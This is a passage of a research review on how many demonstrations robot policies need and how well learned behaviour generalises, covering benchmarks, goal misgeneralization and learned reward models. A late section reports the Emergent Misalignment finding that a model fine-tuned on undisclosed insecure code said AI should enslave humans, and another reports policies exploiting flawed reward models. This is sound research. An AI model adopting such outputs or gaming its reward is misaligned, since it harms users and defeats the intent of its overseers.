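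Small samples make it hard to detect differences in effort. When 15 people choose between two methods, at least 12 must agree for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. If 70% of all users found one method easier, at least 12 of the 15 would choose it only about 30% of the time. The lack of a significant difference in ease for DemPref and FLEX is therefore not evidence that the methods are equally easy.

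Most participants were students or other people from universities, as in DITTO's user study, or employees of a car company. In the DemPref and FLEX studies, the researchers told people what the robot should do, whereas someone teaching a robot at home may have only a vague idea of what they want. The sessions lasted an hour or less, so they cannot show whether people stay careful through the thousands of comparisons some methods need.

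## Measurements of how many demonstrations are needed

To measure how many demonstrations a policy needs, researchers train it on different numbers of demonstrations and keep everything else as constant as they can. A single result, such as success after 50 demonstrations, does not show whether 20 would have been enough. Most measurements so far concern robots trained by behaviour cloning. These measurements also help to show how much earlier training contributed to the policy's success.

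### One task, 12 to 200 demonstrations

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four policies to pick up a green felt ball and put it in a basket while ignoring two red ones. The robot was an SO-101 arm, whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. One operator recorded the demonstrations, which lasted 17 seconds on average. Cowling grouped them into sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200, with each set containing all the smaller ones, and every policy at a given size learned from the same recordings. Each trained model then attempted ten fixed arrangements of the balls, with 30 seconds for each. The study included 1,340 scored attempts over 17 days.

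Two of the policies, a diffusion policy and ACT, had no earlier robot training. ACT is a fairly small network that predicts about three seconds of movement at a time. The other two, the compact SmolVLA and the much larger π0.5, were pre-trained vision-language-action models. The table shows successes out of attempts in the main comparison.

| Policy | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
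| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5, whole action expert trained | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| π0.5, low-rank adaptation | 1/30 | 2/30 | 1/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion policy, trimmed recordings | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |
| Diffusion policy, full recordings | 0/20 | 1/20 | 0/20 | 0/30 | 2/20 |

With 12 or 25 demonstrations, the better version of π0.5 performed far better than everything else. With 100 or 200, ACT did at least as well, though its lead at those sizes could be due to chance. On average, each doubling of the number of demonstrations multiplied ACT's odds of success by 3.9, enough to raise a success rate from 50% to about 80%.

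The camera recordings show that pre-training helped the robot get its gripper around the ball. After 12 demonstrations, the pre-trained π0.5 did this in 27 of 40 attempts and ACT in 6 of 60. With 25 or more demonstrations, π0.5 reached the ball almost every time but often lost its grip, and adding demonstrations did not fix this.

The two versions of π0.5 differ only in which weights Cowling trained. In the first, low-rank adaptation, a common way to save memory, trained added weights equal to 0.07% of the model, and the robot succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts (4%). In the second, Cowling trained the whole action expert, the part of the model that generates movements, which holds 16.7% of the weights, and the robot succeeded in 130 of 200 attempts (65%). Going from 12 to 200 demonstrations made a larger difference than this only for ACT. Low-rank adaptation might have worked with other settings,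 since a tenfold increase in the learning rate raised one model from 0 to 5 successes in ten attempts. But anyone who had tried only the low-rank version would have concluded that π0.5 could not learn the task from 200 demonstrations.

Editing the recordings also mattered more than adding new ones. The operator typically stayed still for about the first 2.8 seconds of a demonstration, and the diffusion policy learned to do the same, failing to start in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the idle opening, the policy failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts. SmolVLA, trained on the uncut recordings, failed to start in 94 of 200.

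The flat part of π0.5's curve is hard to interpret. Cowling trained each policy for a fixed number of steps regardless of data set size, so π0.5 went through the 12 demonstrations 31 times but the 200 demonstrations only about twice. The curve may have flattened because π0.5 needed more training, rather than because it had reached its limit. It may also have flattened because the model's vision-language part stayed frozen. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) found in simulation that freezing this part lowered π0.5's performance by 23 percentage points on one group of tasks and 51 on another.

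The experiment used one task, one arm and one operator, who knew which policy was running. Two tests of the same trained model on the same ten arrangements differed by two successes on average. The advantage of π0.5 at 12 and 25 demonstrations is too large for this noise to explain, but the number of demonstrations at which ACT catches up is uncertain.

### Too few demonstrations or too little training

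A model trained on five demonstrations can fail because five are too few or because training stopped too early. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *ScaleVLA*. They took vision-language models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, connected each to the same untrained action network, and trained only that network on simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. LIBERO's Goal group has ten short tasks, and its Long group has ten tasks with several stages.

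With five demonstrations per task and 5,000 training updates, the 2-billion model succeeded in 39.4% of Goal attempts and the 552-billion model in 77.4%. Yu and colleagues then varied the number of updates but kept five demonstrations per task.

| Updates | Goal, 2 billion | Goal, 552 billion | Long, 2 billion | Long, 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 33.4% | 77.8% | 10.4% | 46.4% |
| 5,000 | 39.4% | 77.4% | 24.0% | 62.2% |
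| 10,000 | 51.4% | 76.4% | 39.0% | 67.0% |
| 20,000 | 67.4% | 77.2% | 50.6% | 71.8% |
| 40,000 | 69.6% | – | 55.2% | – |

On Goal, the large model's lead fell from 38 points at 5,000 updates to 10 at 20,000, so about three quarters of its apparent advantage came from learning faster from the same data. On Long, the lead fell from 38 points to 21, and this larger remaining lead is stronger evidence that the large model needs fewer demonstrations.

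The distinction matters in practice because recording demonstrations takes a person's time, while further training only takes computer time. Doubling the demonstrations to ten per task, with 5,000 updates, raised the small model's Goal score to 55.0%. Keeping five demonstrations and training four times as long raised it to 67.4%. A team that compared the models only at 5,000 updates might record more demonstrations when it could have trained longer instead.

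The same problem affects the paper's headline comparison, in which the large model scored 87.8% with ten demonstrations per task and the small one scored 85.6% with 50. Both models had 5,000 training updates. The small model had already reached 85.2% with 25 demonstrations, so the same data could support a 2.5-fold reduction in demonstrations instead of a fivefold one. Each figure comes from 500 test attempts on a single trained model, and chance could easily produce a difference of two points. The comparison at five demonstrations is more reliable, although Yu and colleagues scaled the robot's movements with statistics from the full data set, so even those models used a little information from the other recordings.

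### What earlier robot training saves

The vision-language models in *ScaleVLA* supplied knowledge of images and text, but the action network had no earlier training in robot control. Chand and Villa Floran measured the effect of such training by comparing π0.5 with its predecessor, π0. The two have the same architecture and differ mainly in how Physical Intelligence pre-trained them. Across four groups of LIBERO tasks, π0.5 matched π0 with between a fifth and a half as many demonstrations. On the Long group, π0.5 scored 63.5% with 25 demonstrations, while π0 scored 49.8% with 100.

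These counts cover a whole group of ten tasks, whereas Yu and colleagues count per task, so 50 demonstrations here equal five in their paper. With the units matched, π0.5, which has about 3.6 billion parameters, scored about as well on Long with 25 demonstrations as the 552-billion-parameter model did with 50 demonstrations and 5,000 updates. The training procedures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the result suggests that experience with robots can make up for a much smaller model.

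Ordinary benchmark results don't show these differences. With the full data set of several hundred demonstrations, five of the six models that Chand and Villa Floran tested scored 97–99% on LIBERO's Spatial group, but with 50 demonstrations they scored between 31% and 94%. Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 learned more from small data sets than its two successors on three of LIBERO's four groups, although the successors' developers reported better performance without fine-tuning.

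*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM Team, 2025) gives the most careful estimate of how many demonstrations multitask pretraining saves on physical robots. A large behaviour model is a policy trained on many tasks at once. The team trained one on about 1,695 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned it on individual tasks, and compared it with policies of the same design trained on only one task.

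The evaluators did not know which policy they were testing. For each starting arrangement, they ran all the policies in random order and reset the scene between runs by matching the camera view to a reference image. Each policy made 50 attempts at each physical task, and other staff rechecked about a quarter of the scores. Few of the robot experiments described earlier had any of these safeguards.

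The fine-tuned model needed a third to a fifth as much task data to match single-task policies. In one physical test, setting a breakfast table, it did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the single-task policy did with all of them. Performance rose steadily with the amount of pre-training data, most clearly when task data were scarce. With plenty of task demonstrations, less pre-training was enough. This fits Cowling's study, where π0.5 lost its advantage at around 100 demonstrations.

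Both kinds of policy used image features from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, so the estimate covers only what the robot data added. The Toyota team trained each policy only once, and a coding error scaled some of the pre-training data incorrectly. A smaller simulated test suggested that the error had little effect under normal conditions. Without fine-tuning, the large model did no better overall than the single-task policies, so pre-training reduced but did not remove the need for task demonstrations.

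### Varied scenes or repeated demonstrations

A hundred demonstrations with one bottle on one table contain less information than a hundred spread over many bottles and rooms. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured this difference using more than 40,000 demonstrations recorded with handheld grippers and more than 15,000 tests on physical robots. For two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse, the study varied the number of objects, rooms, and demonstrations per object or room. It tested every policy on objects or in rooms that were not in the policy's training data.

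Adding new objects and rooms improved performance much more than adding demonstrations with the same ones. Training on eight objects gave a score above 0.8 out of 1 on new objects, and training on 32 gave a score above 0.9. In the pouring task with 32 objects, about 15 demonstrations per object worked nearly as well as all 120. With only eight objects, the same reduction clearly hurt performance. Adding rooms also helped when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. The score approximately followed a power law, so each doubling of the number of objects or rooms had a roughly constant proportional effect.

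To then apply this to two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, four people spent an afternoon collecting data. The resulting policies succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new places. The recommended recipe is 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each, for a total of 1,600. That is far more than would count as few in this field. Someone who needs a robot to work at one bench with one set of parts can use far fewer, as Cowling did, so a demonstration count means little unless the range of situations is also given.

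### Control without task demonstrations

By late 2026, general-purpose models could control robot arms with no demonstrations of the task. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon et al., 2026) tested nine such models on a physical two-armed robot. A model received an instruction and camera images, chose a position for each gripper, saw the result and chose again, up to 40 times. Each model configuration made 20 attempts at each of six tasks. The strongest models averaged 45–48% of the available points, mostly by completing part of a task. Five of the nine models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, but none ever stood up both bottles.

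Scores on this test doubled roughly every 54 days between July and October 2026, but they can double only about once more before reaching the 100% maximum. The grading may have raised the scores, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the competing models, graded all the attempts from video, and an attempt kept its points even if the robot later undid its progress. The 40-action limit lowered them. Leet and colleagues describe another study in which Astra could also write its own control programs. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task configurations, though attempts could take tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

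In simulation, Astra has beaten policies trained on demonstrations. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts (92%), compared with 61% for the best entry on the benchmark's leaderboard, which was trained on the benchmark's demonstrations. That entry's developers report 75.5% with nine times as much data. On another benchmark, RoboDojo, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) found that Astra averaged 22.5%, about three points above the best public policy, but did worse than that policy on tasks that needed precision, memory or many steps. Results for memory therefore depend heavily on the benchmark and on how the model connects to the robot.

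Some of the skill comes from the software that connects the model to the robot. In most of these tests, the model chooses where the gripper should go and ordinary software works out the joint angles. *Embo-Harness* (2026) found that the model's success rate fell by 23 points to 20% when it had to choose the joint angles itself.

These models save the work of recording demonstrations but need more computation for every attempt. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports that 50 attempts at direct control used 1.13 billion tokens (the fragments of text and images that such models process), or about 23 million per attempt. A 30-second simulated walk took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or almost three hours with the simulation paused. By contrast, a small cloned policy such as ACT runs at full speed on a consumer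 graphics card.

### The cost of each method

The methods described so far seem to need few demonstrations for different reasons. The table gives one example of each and lists the data and models it depended on.

| Method and example | Demonstrations | Human labels | Data from earlier tasks | Practice attempts | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DemPref, reaching with an arm | 1 | 15 comparisons | None | In simulation | None, but hand-chosen features |
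| Few-shot preference learning, simulated manipulation | 0 | 200–2,500 comparisons, answered by a program | 1.5 million comparisons | In simulation | Reward model from the earlier tasks |
| Ibarz and colleagues, Atari | 3–9 episodes | 6,800 comparisons | None | 50 million steps | None |
| Knife peeling | 50–200 strokes | A rating for each stroke and two thickness labels a second | None | None | Image-segmentation model |
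| Freeform Preference Learning, plating toast | 148 | 1,477 judgements | π0.5's robot data | 128 | π0.5 |
| PHIL, lemon in a drawer | 10 | 5 correction episodes | X-VLA's robot data | 5, during the corrections | X-VLA |
| DITTO, one author's style | 7 texts | None | General text and instructions | 280 generated answers | Mistral 7B Instruct |
| ACT, ball in a basket | 100 | None | None | None | Image encoder |
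| π0.5, ball in a basket | 25 | None | Data from many robots | None | π0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, RoboDojo | 0 | None | General pre-training | None | GPT-6 Astra |

Astra and few-shot preference learning use the fewest demonstrations, and ACT uses nearly the most. ACT, DemPref, the Atari method and knife peeling use the least data from earlier tasks, while few-shot preference learning uses among the most. The Atari method needs only a handful of recorded episodes, but it needs the most human labels and practice. DITTO's low counts depend on starting from an instruction-trained model. The tasks and success rates differ from row to row, so none of these comparisons shows which method is best.

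Two methods can differ a hundredfold in the number of demonstrations they use and still take a similar amount of a person's time. ACT's 100 demonstrations amount to about 29 minutes of recorded movement, roughly as long as DemPref's users spent teaching an arm, though the ACT figure leaves out the time spent resetting the balls.

### Paying for pre-training once

Defenders of pre-trained models reply that pre-training data should not count against each new task, because pre-training happens once and everyone shares the result. This is largely right for a person choosing a method today. Someone who downloads π0.5 and records 25 demonstrations spends a few minutes recording, regardless of how much went into building the model.

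The organisation that builds the model saves demonstration time overall only if enough tasks share it. The Toyota team's own recordings average about an hour per task. If a new task needed an hour of demonstrations from scratch, a three- to fivefold saving would spare 40 to 48 minutes, and it would take roughly 2,100 to 2,500 new tasks to save as much time as the 1,695 hours of data used to build the model. Other groups had already collected about 1,150 of those hours. If only the team's own 545 hours are counted, about 680 to 820 tasks would be enough. Fewer would be needed if the tasks were harder, because harder tasks need more demonstrations.

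The saving also requires a new task that resembles the old ones. *Any2Act* (2026) studies policies that take a single demonstration as input and then perform the task without further training. It notes that one demonstration shows such a policy what to do but cannot supply a skill missing from its earlier training, such as handling soft objects. Every policy needed fine-tuning on additional data for those tasks. Some computing requirements also recur with every use. The 552-billion-parameter model in *ScaleVLA* needs four data-centre graphics processors to run, and Astra processes millions of tokens per attempt.

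If π0.5 learns a task from 25 demonstrations and ACT needs 100, the difference mostly comes from π0.5's pretraining rather than its learning method, since both learned the task by behaviour cloning. To show that a new algorithm learns from less data, researchers have to compare it with another algorithm that starts from the same model and trains for long enough.

### Demonstrations and feedback together

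All of these measurements vary only the number of demonstrations, so they cannot show whether a person's next hour is better spent recording more demonstrations or judging the robot's attempts. Very few experiments have varied both demonstrations and feedback. Palan et al. and Ibarz et al. did, but in simulation with scripted teachers. Jiang et al. varied the number of demonstrations on a physical arm, but not the number of correction episodes.

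Feedback might matter more as starting models improve. In a pilot study, *VICTR* (2026) gave Astra ten demonstrations of a task as part of its input and found that they helped Astra less than they helped π0.5. *VICTR* suggests that a model like Astra may gain more from its own earlier attempts, marked as successes or failures, but does not test this.

A direct test on a physical robot would be feasible. Combining four numbers of demonstrations with four amounts of feedback gives 16 conditions. With 40 attempts in each, the test would need 640 attempts, less than half the number Cowling ran on a single low-cost arm. Collecting the feedback would take extra time, because people would have to judge or correct each policy's attempts.

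## Tests outside the demonstrated cases

The claim that a taught behaviour carries over to new cases can mean at least four things, and a test of one gives little evidence about the others.

| New case | Example | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | Another potato, or a new email prompt for DITTO | The policy copes with ordinary variation |
| New category | A pear, for a policy trained on apples | The skill also suits a similar object |
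| New combination | Fast placement on the right-hand peg, demonstrated only slowly there | The policy can recombine what it learned |
| Separated cues | A large blue cube beside a small red one, when the large cube had always been red | Which cue the policy follows |

Suppose that in every demonstration the robot picked up the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube was always red. The policy may have learned to choose by size or by colour. The robot would make the same choice under either rule if it were tested with another large red cube, a large red ball, or a new task of picking up the large red cube and stacking it. A failure in these tests wouldn't identify the rule either, because the robot may have chosen an object and then dropped it. To show which rule the policy learned, a test has to separate size from colour, for example by offering a small red cube and a large blue one.

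Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state this precisely. They compare the intended goal with a proxy goal, one that calls for much the same behaviour in training. A situation $\theta$ fails to distinguish the two if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\text{proxy}}(\pi;\theta)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\text{intended}}(\pi;\theta),$$

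where $V$ is the average score a policy earns in that situation. Training in such situations never penalises a policy for pursuing the proxy perfectly, however many of them there are.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the trained agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal.

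Such an agent can still collect many coins by accident. In a *CoinRun* replication by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), the agent collected the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.5%. Without that baseline, 59.1% might look like partial success at learning the goal.

Armstrong and colleagues had trained the agent on 100,000 different levels. That variety taught it to deal with obstacles, but not whether the coin or the end of the level mattered. Even a little variety in the coin's position helped much more. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

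An agent relied more persistently on position in a maze where it had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese in a region around the top right corner, and the agent continued to rely on location until that region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training made that choice wrong, so whether it was a mistake depends only on what the designer intended.

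Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a few training levels that separate the coin from the end of the level may not be enough to teach a policy to pursue the coin. If 2% of levels do this, and scores run from 0 to 1, a policy that ignores the coin loses at most 0.02 points on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best score can therefore produce that policy. They proved only that this can happen, and Langosco's agents did learn from such exceptions. The proposed remedy is to keep training on the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. This makes the policy robust in theory and helped in experiments, but it requires a reliable score in those unusual levels, so people have to judge them too when the score comes from human feedback.

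The CoinRun agents learned by reinforcement learning on a programmed reward that was correct in every training level, without demonstrations or human judgements. Armstrong's agent practised for 200 million steps. How often such agents pick the wrong goal is therefore weak evidence of how often a robot that copies 20 recordings would do so.

The ambiguity does carry over, because it comes from the training situations and any algorithm has to resolve it. Small data sets make it worse. If 2% of scenes separate two cues, a random sample of 20 demonstrations has a 67% chance of containing no such scene, compared with 2% for a sample of 200. Someone who records every demonstration at one bench with one set of objects may never record a scene that separates the cues.

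### Robot policies in altered scenes

Robot policies trained on demonstrations often rely on cues of this kind. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard LIBERO test repeats the training tasks with barely visible changes in the objects' starting positions. Their version also changes the objects' appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. Models that scored above 90% on the standard test fell close to zero when the positions or the task changed. The best result they highlight with moved objects was 38%, for π0.5 on the Goal tasks.

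The policies had learned routines tied to a scene. One model had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. It made almost the same movement when they replaced the instruction with "xxx". If a training scene always comes with the same instruction, a policy can score perfectly without using the instruction.

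*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for two of those models and for *JevVLA* (2026), a more recent method.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | JevVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.1% | – |
| Camera position | 15.8% | 59.7% | 76.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 65.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 81.3% |
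| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 87.9% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 87.0% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 83.1% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 84.1% |

OpenVLA-OFT's high score on reworded instructions is misleading. When Fei and colleagues gave it a blank instruction, its success on LIBERO's Object tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object. Rewording an instruction doesn't change which object the robot should fetch, so the model could pass that test by relying on the scene alone. The layout scores also combine very different results. Several models did well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target object moved.

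Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since improved considerably. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8%, about two points above π0.5's. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy scored 96.8% on the standard tasks and, without further training, 80.0% on 10,030 altered versions of them.

Progress on the hardest parts of LIBERO-PRO has been slower. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports results for scenes where the instruction asks for something new and scenes where objects have swapped places. The averages below cover four groups of tasks.

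| Policy | New request in a familiar scene | Swapped positions |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 0.5% |
| X-VLA | 6.8% | 0.8% |
| π0.5 | 1.3% | 20.8% |
| Video Prediction Policy 2 | 47.8% | 42.3% |

A single average for LIBERO-PRO can therefore be misleading. π0.5 averages 11% over these two kinds of change but about 53% in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026), which also includes reworded instructions and altered objects in the average. The method introduced in that paper averaged 51%, but it scored 93% on reworded instructions and 18% on changed positions.

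Further practice in familiar scenes doesn't necessarily help a policy handle changed ones. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) compares a policy before and after refinement by reinforcement learning. Both versions did well under the original conditions, and both failed every attempt at five tasks once two objects had swapped places. That refinement did not use human comparisons, and most of the policies in these benchmarks had no feedback stage. The results show problems that demonstrations leave unsolved, but not whether human feedback could solve them.

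### New tasks from separate demonstrations

Recombining demonstrated movements works much better when the system receives the goal directly. Freitag, Combrink and Figueroa (2026), in *Zero-Shot Generalization from Motion Demonstrations to New Tasks*, treat a set of demonstrations as a map. They divide each recorded motion into overlapping regions, each with a simple rule for which way to move, and look for a route through regions from different demonstrations. Two regions are connected if their data overlap enough and the motion in the first points at least partly towards the second. With the settings used in the experiments, the cost of a connection is

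$$W_{ij}=\frac{d_{ij}^{\,2}}{\cos\varphi_{ij}},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the centres of the two regions and $\varphi_{ij}$ is the angle between the demonstrated direction and the direction of the next region. A 10 cm step straight ahead costs 100, and the same step at 60 degrees to the demonstrated direction costs 200. Two straight steps of 5 cm cost only 50 in total, so the route tends to stay close to recorded motion.

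In one simulated test, three demonstrations had six start and end points, which gave 30 possible journeys. The best versions of the method completed 97.5–100% of them, while a single policy fitted to all three demonstrations completed about a third. Freitag and colleagues then recorded three short demonstrations on a physical arm, with two runs of each. By combining and reversing them, the arm carried out two pick-and-place tasks that nobody had shown it.

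The method succeeds partly because an engineer supplies the coordinates of each target and specifies which motions the robot may run backwards, so the system never has to infer what the demonstrator wanted. Freitag and colleagues note that it does not account for objects that move or obstacles that appear after the recordings. With the method, a few demonstrations can cover many new routes through a fixed workspace, which is useful in a factory but doesn't address the failures in LIBERO-PRO.

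*Encore* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did address those failures, using demonstrations as evidence for a coding agent instead of as training data. The agent reads three demonstrations, writes a program to control the robot and revises it over a few practice attempts without being told whether they succeeded. For LIBERO-PRO's new requests, it receives demonstrations of two other tasks and must decide which part of each to reuse. Across the changed positions and new requests combined, the finished programs succeeded in 96.3% of 3,000 attempts.

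However, the agent also reached 94.9% without any demonstrations. The demonstrations mainly sped up the search. For new requests, the first program worked at least once in 18 of 30 tasks with demonstrations, compared with one of 30 without. In two tasks, the demonstrations determined whether the agent succeeded, helping in one and hurting in the other. Demonstrations of opening a middle drawer showed a downward pull that also opened the bottom drawer, raising success from 0 to 50 out of 50. In the task of putting a plate on a cabinet, the agent with demonstrations gave up early and scored 0, while the agent without them kept searching and scored 50.

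Kang and colleagues also tested instructions that left the goal unclear, such as a request to build a tower that didn't specify which tower. On ten tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark, programs written with demonstrations succeeded in 95 of 450 attempts, while those written without them never succeeded. Demonstrations helped most when they showed the goal. These results are not directly comparable with those of trained policies on LIBERO-PRO, because the agent practised in the altered scenes before the final test.

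Other claims about recombination have weaker support. *DexStitch* (2026) describes a way to learn reusable skills from videos of people but tests only one fixed sequence of four skills, and it acknowledges that new orders would be a more direct test. In *LIBERO-PRO*, a policy could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on separately, but it consistently failed when given one instruction to do both.

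### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models can also extend a behavior well beyond the kind of task shown in the examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't tell the user about the flaws. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

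In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The answers contained the same kind of code, but the broad effect disappeared, so the code alone had not caused it. The original examples fit both a narrow lesson about code and a broad one about harming the user, and the model partly learned the broad one. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues found similar effects with other narrow data, including bad medical advice.

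These training sets are hundreds of times larger than DITTO's seven texts. In Betley and colleagues' tests, 500 distinct examples had a much weaker effect than 6,000, even with a similar amount of training, so the finding doesn't imply that a few emails would have the same effect. The main experiment also had no preference stage after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether human comparisons would have revealed the problem. Comparisons limited to coding requests might well have missed it.

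### Accurate reward models and bad policies

With human feedback, the reward model can also learn the wrong cue, because it has to infer the goal from people's judgements. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied reward misidentification in three simulated tasks: a two-jointed arm reaching for a target, a robot feeding a person with a spoon, and a robot scratching an itch on a person's arm.

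The researchers generated attempts by adding different amounts of random action to an expert policy. A program then compared the attempts using the true score. The researchers trained reward models on 780, 7,140 or 52,326 of these comparisons and tested them on 1,770 comparisons of separate attempts. They also used reinforcement learning to train a policy on each reward model.

| Task | Test accuracy, largest set | Success, 780 comparisons | Success, 7,140 | Success, 52,326 | Success with the true score |
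|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models were correct on more than 90% of unseen pairs, yet the policies almost always failed at two of the three tasks. The reward models trained on the largest set scored the failed policies higher than good ones, so poor reinforcement learning did not cause the failures. For example, the learned score averaged 45 points for the reaching policy and 3 for a policy trained on the true score.

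The policies had learned behaviour that the comparisons did not cover. The reaching arm folded up and spun because faster joint movement was weakly correlated with better attempts in the data, and nobody had compared attempts with extreme speeds. In the feeding task, nearly every recorded attempt approached the mouth from the front. The reward model therefore learned to give more reward the further the spoon moved in that direction, and the policy moved it past the mouth and behind the person's head. The held-out comparisons contained only new examples of the same kinds of attempts, so they could not reveal either mistake.

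Distractor features made the problem worse in the reaching task. The true score for reaching depends only on the distance to the target and the force the arm uses, but the reward model's inputs also included joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Performance improved almost steadily as Tien and colleagues removed these extra inputs. Removing distractors did not help with feeding, because the misused feature was the direction from spoon to mouth, which the true score also uses.

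Label errors harmed the policy more than one would expect from the reward model's test accuracy. The researchers tried four kinds of imperfect teacher modelled on those in *B-Pref*. One teacher judged close calls nearly at random, though fewer than 3% of its labels were wrong. With this teacher, the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect teacher, but the policy did far worse. Choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy would not have avoided the problem, since one model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

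A different failure occurred when the reward model had no information about where the food was. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true score succeeded 99.0% of the time without the same information, so the food's location was needed to learn what the teacher valued but not to feed the person.

Larger reward models did not reliably help. Tien and colleagues also used a second network to detect when the policy strayed from the situations in the comparisons, and penalised it for straying, but the policy exploited that network's errors too and did even worse. This result does not rule out the penalty used for language models, which is based on the policy's own probabilities and needs no separate detector. The scratching robot improved drastically when the researchers gave the reward model a ready-made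 signal for a successful scratch, but this requires knowing the right feature beforehand.

None of these learners started from demonstrations. A base policy might have kept the arm from spinning during early training, but it would not have corrected a score that favoured spinning.

### Which comparisons separate the cues

Whether human feedback helps depends on what people compare. In the cube example, suppose the reward model gives $u$ points for being large and $v$ points for being red. In the familiar scene, the large red cube scores $u+v$ and the small blue one scores 0. In a new scene, the large blue cube scores $u$ and the small red one scores $v$. The Bradley–Terry model gives the following predictions for three possible reward models.

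| Points for size, $u$ | Points for colour, $v$ | Familiar pair: large red preferred | New pair: large blue preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% |

More comparisons of the familiar pair cannot separate these reward models, because the loss on those comparisons depends only on $u+v$. One preference for the large blue cube increases the likelihood of the first model relative to the last by a factor of about 55.

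Somebody still has to create the new scene. If the demonstrations and practice attempts all use a large red cube and a small blue one, another round of feedback only adds more pairs of the same kind. A policy can produce new pairs by behaving in new ways, as when Ibarz and colleagues' teachers saw an exploit and marked it down, but it cannot change the cubes' colors.

Feedback on new behaviour is not always enough either. Tien and colleagues collected ten attempts from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with earlier attempts, updated the reward model and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. Continued feedback corrected such errors in Atari but not in these experiments, so its effectiveness depends on the task and the training procedure.

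In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) asked how to choose comparisons when the attempts are already recorded. They built six small grid tasks with misleading cues. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. In attempts that go straight to the goal and stop there, the water settles only when the agent succeeds, so these attempts don't distinguish still water from success.

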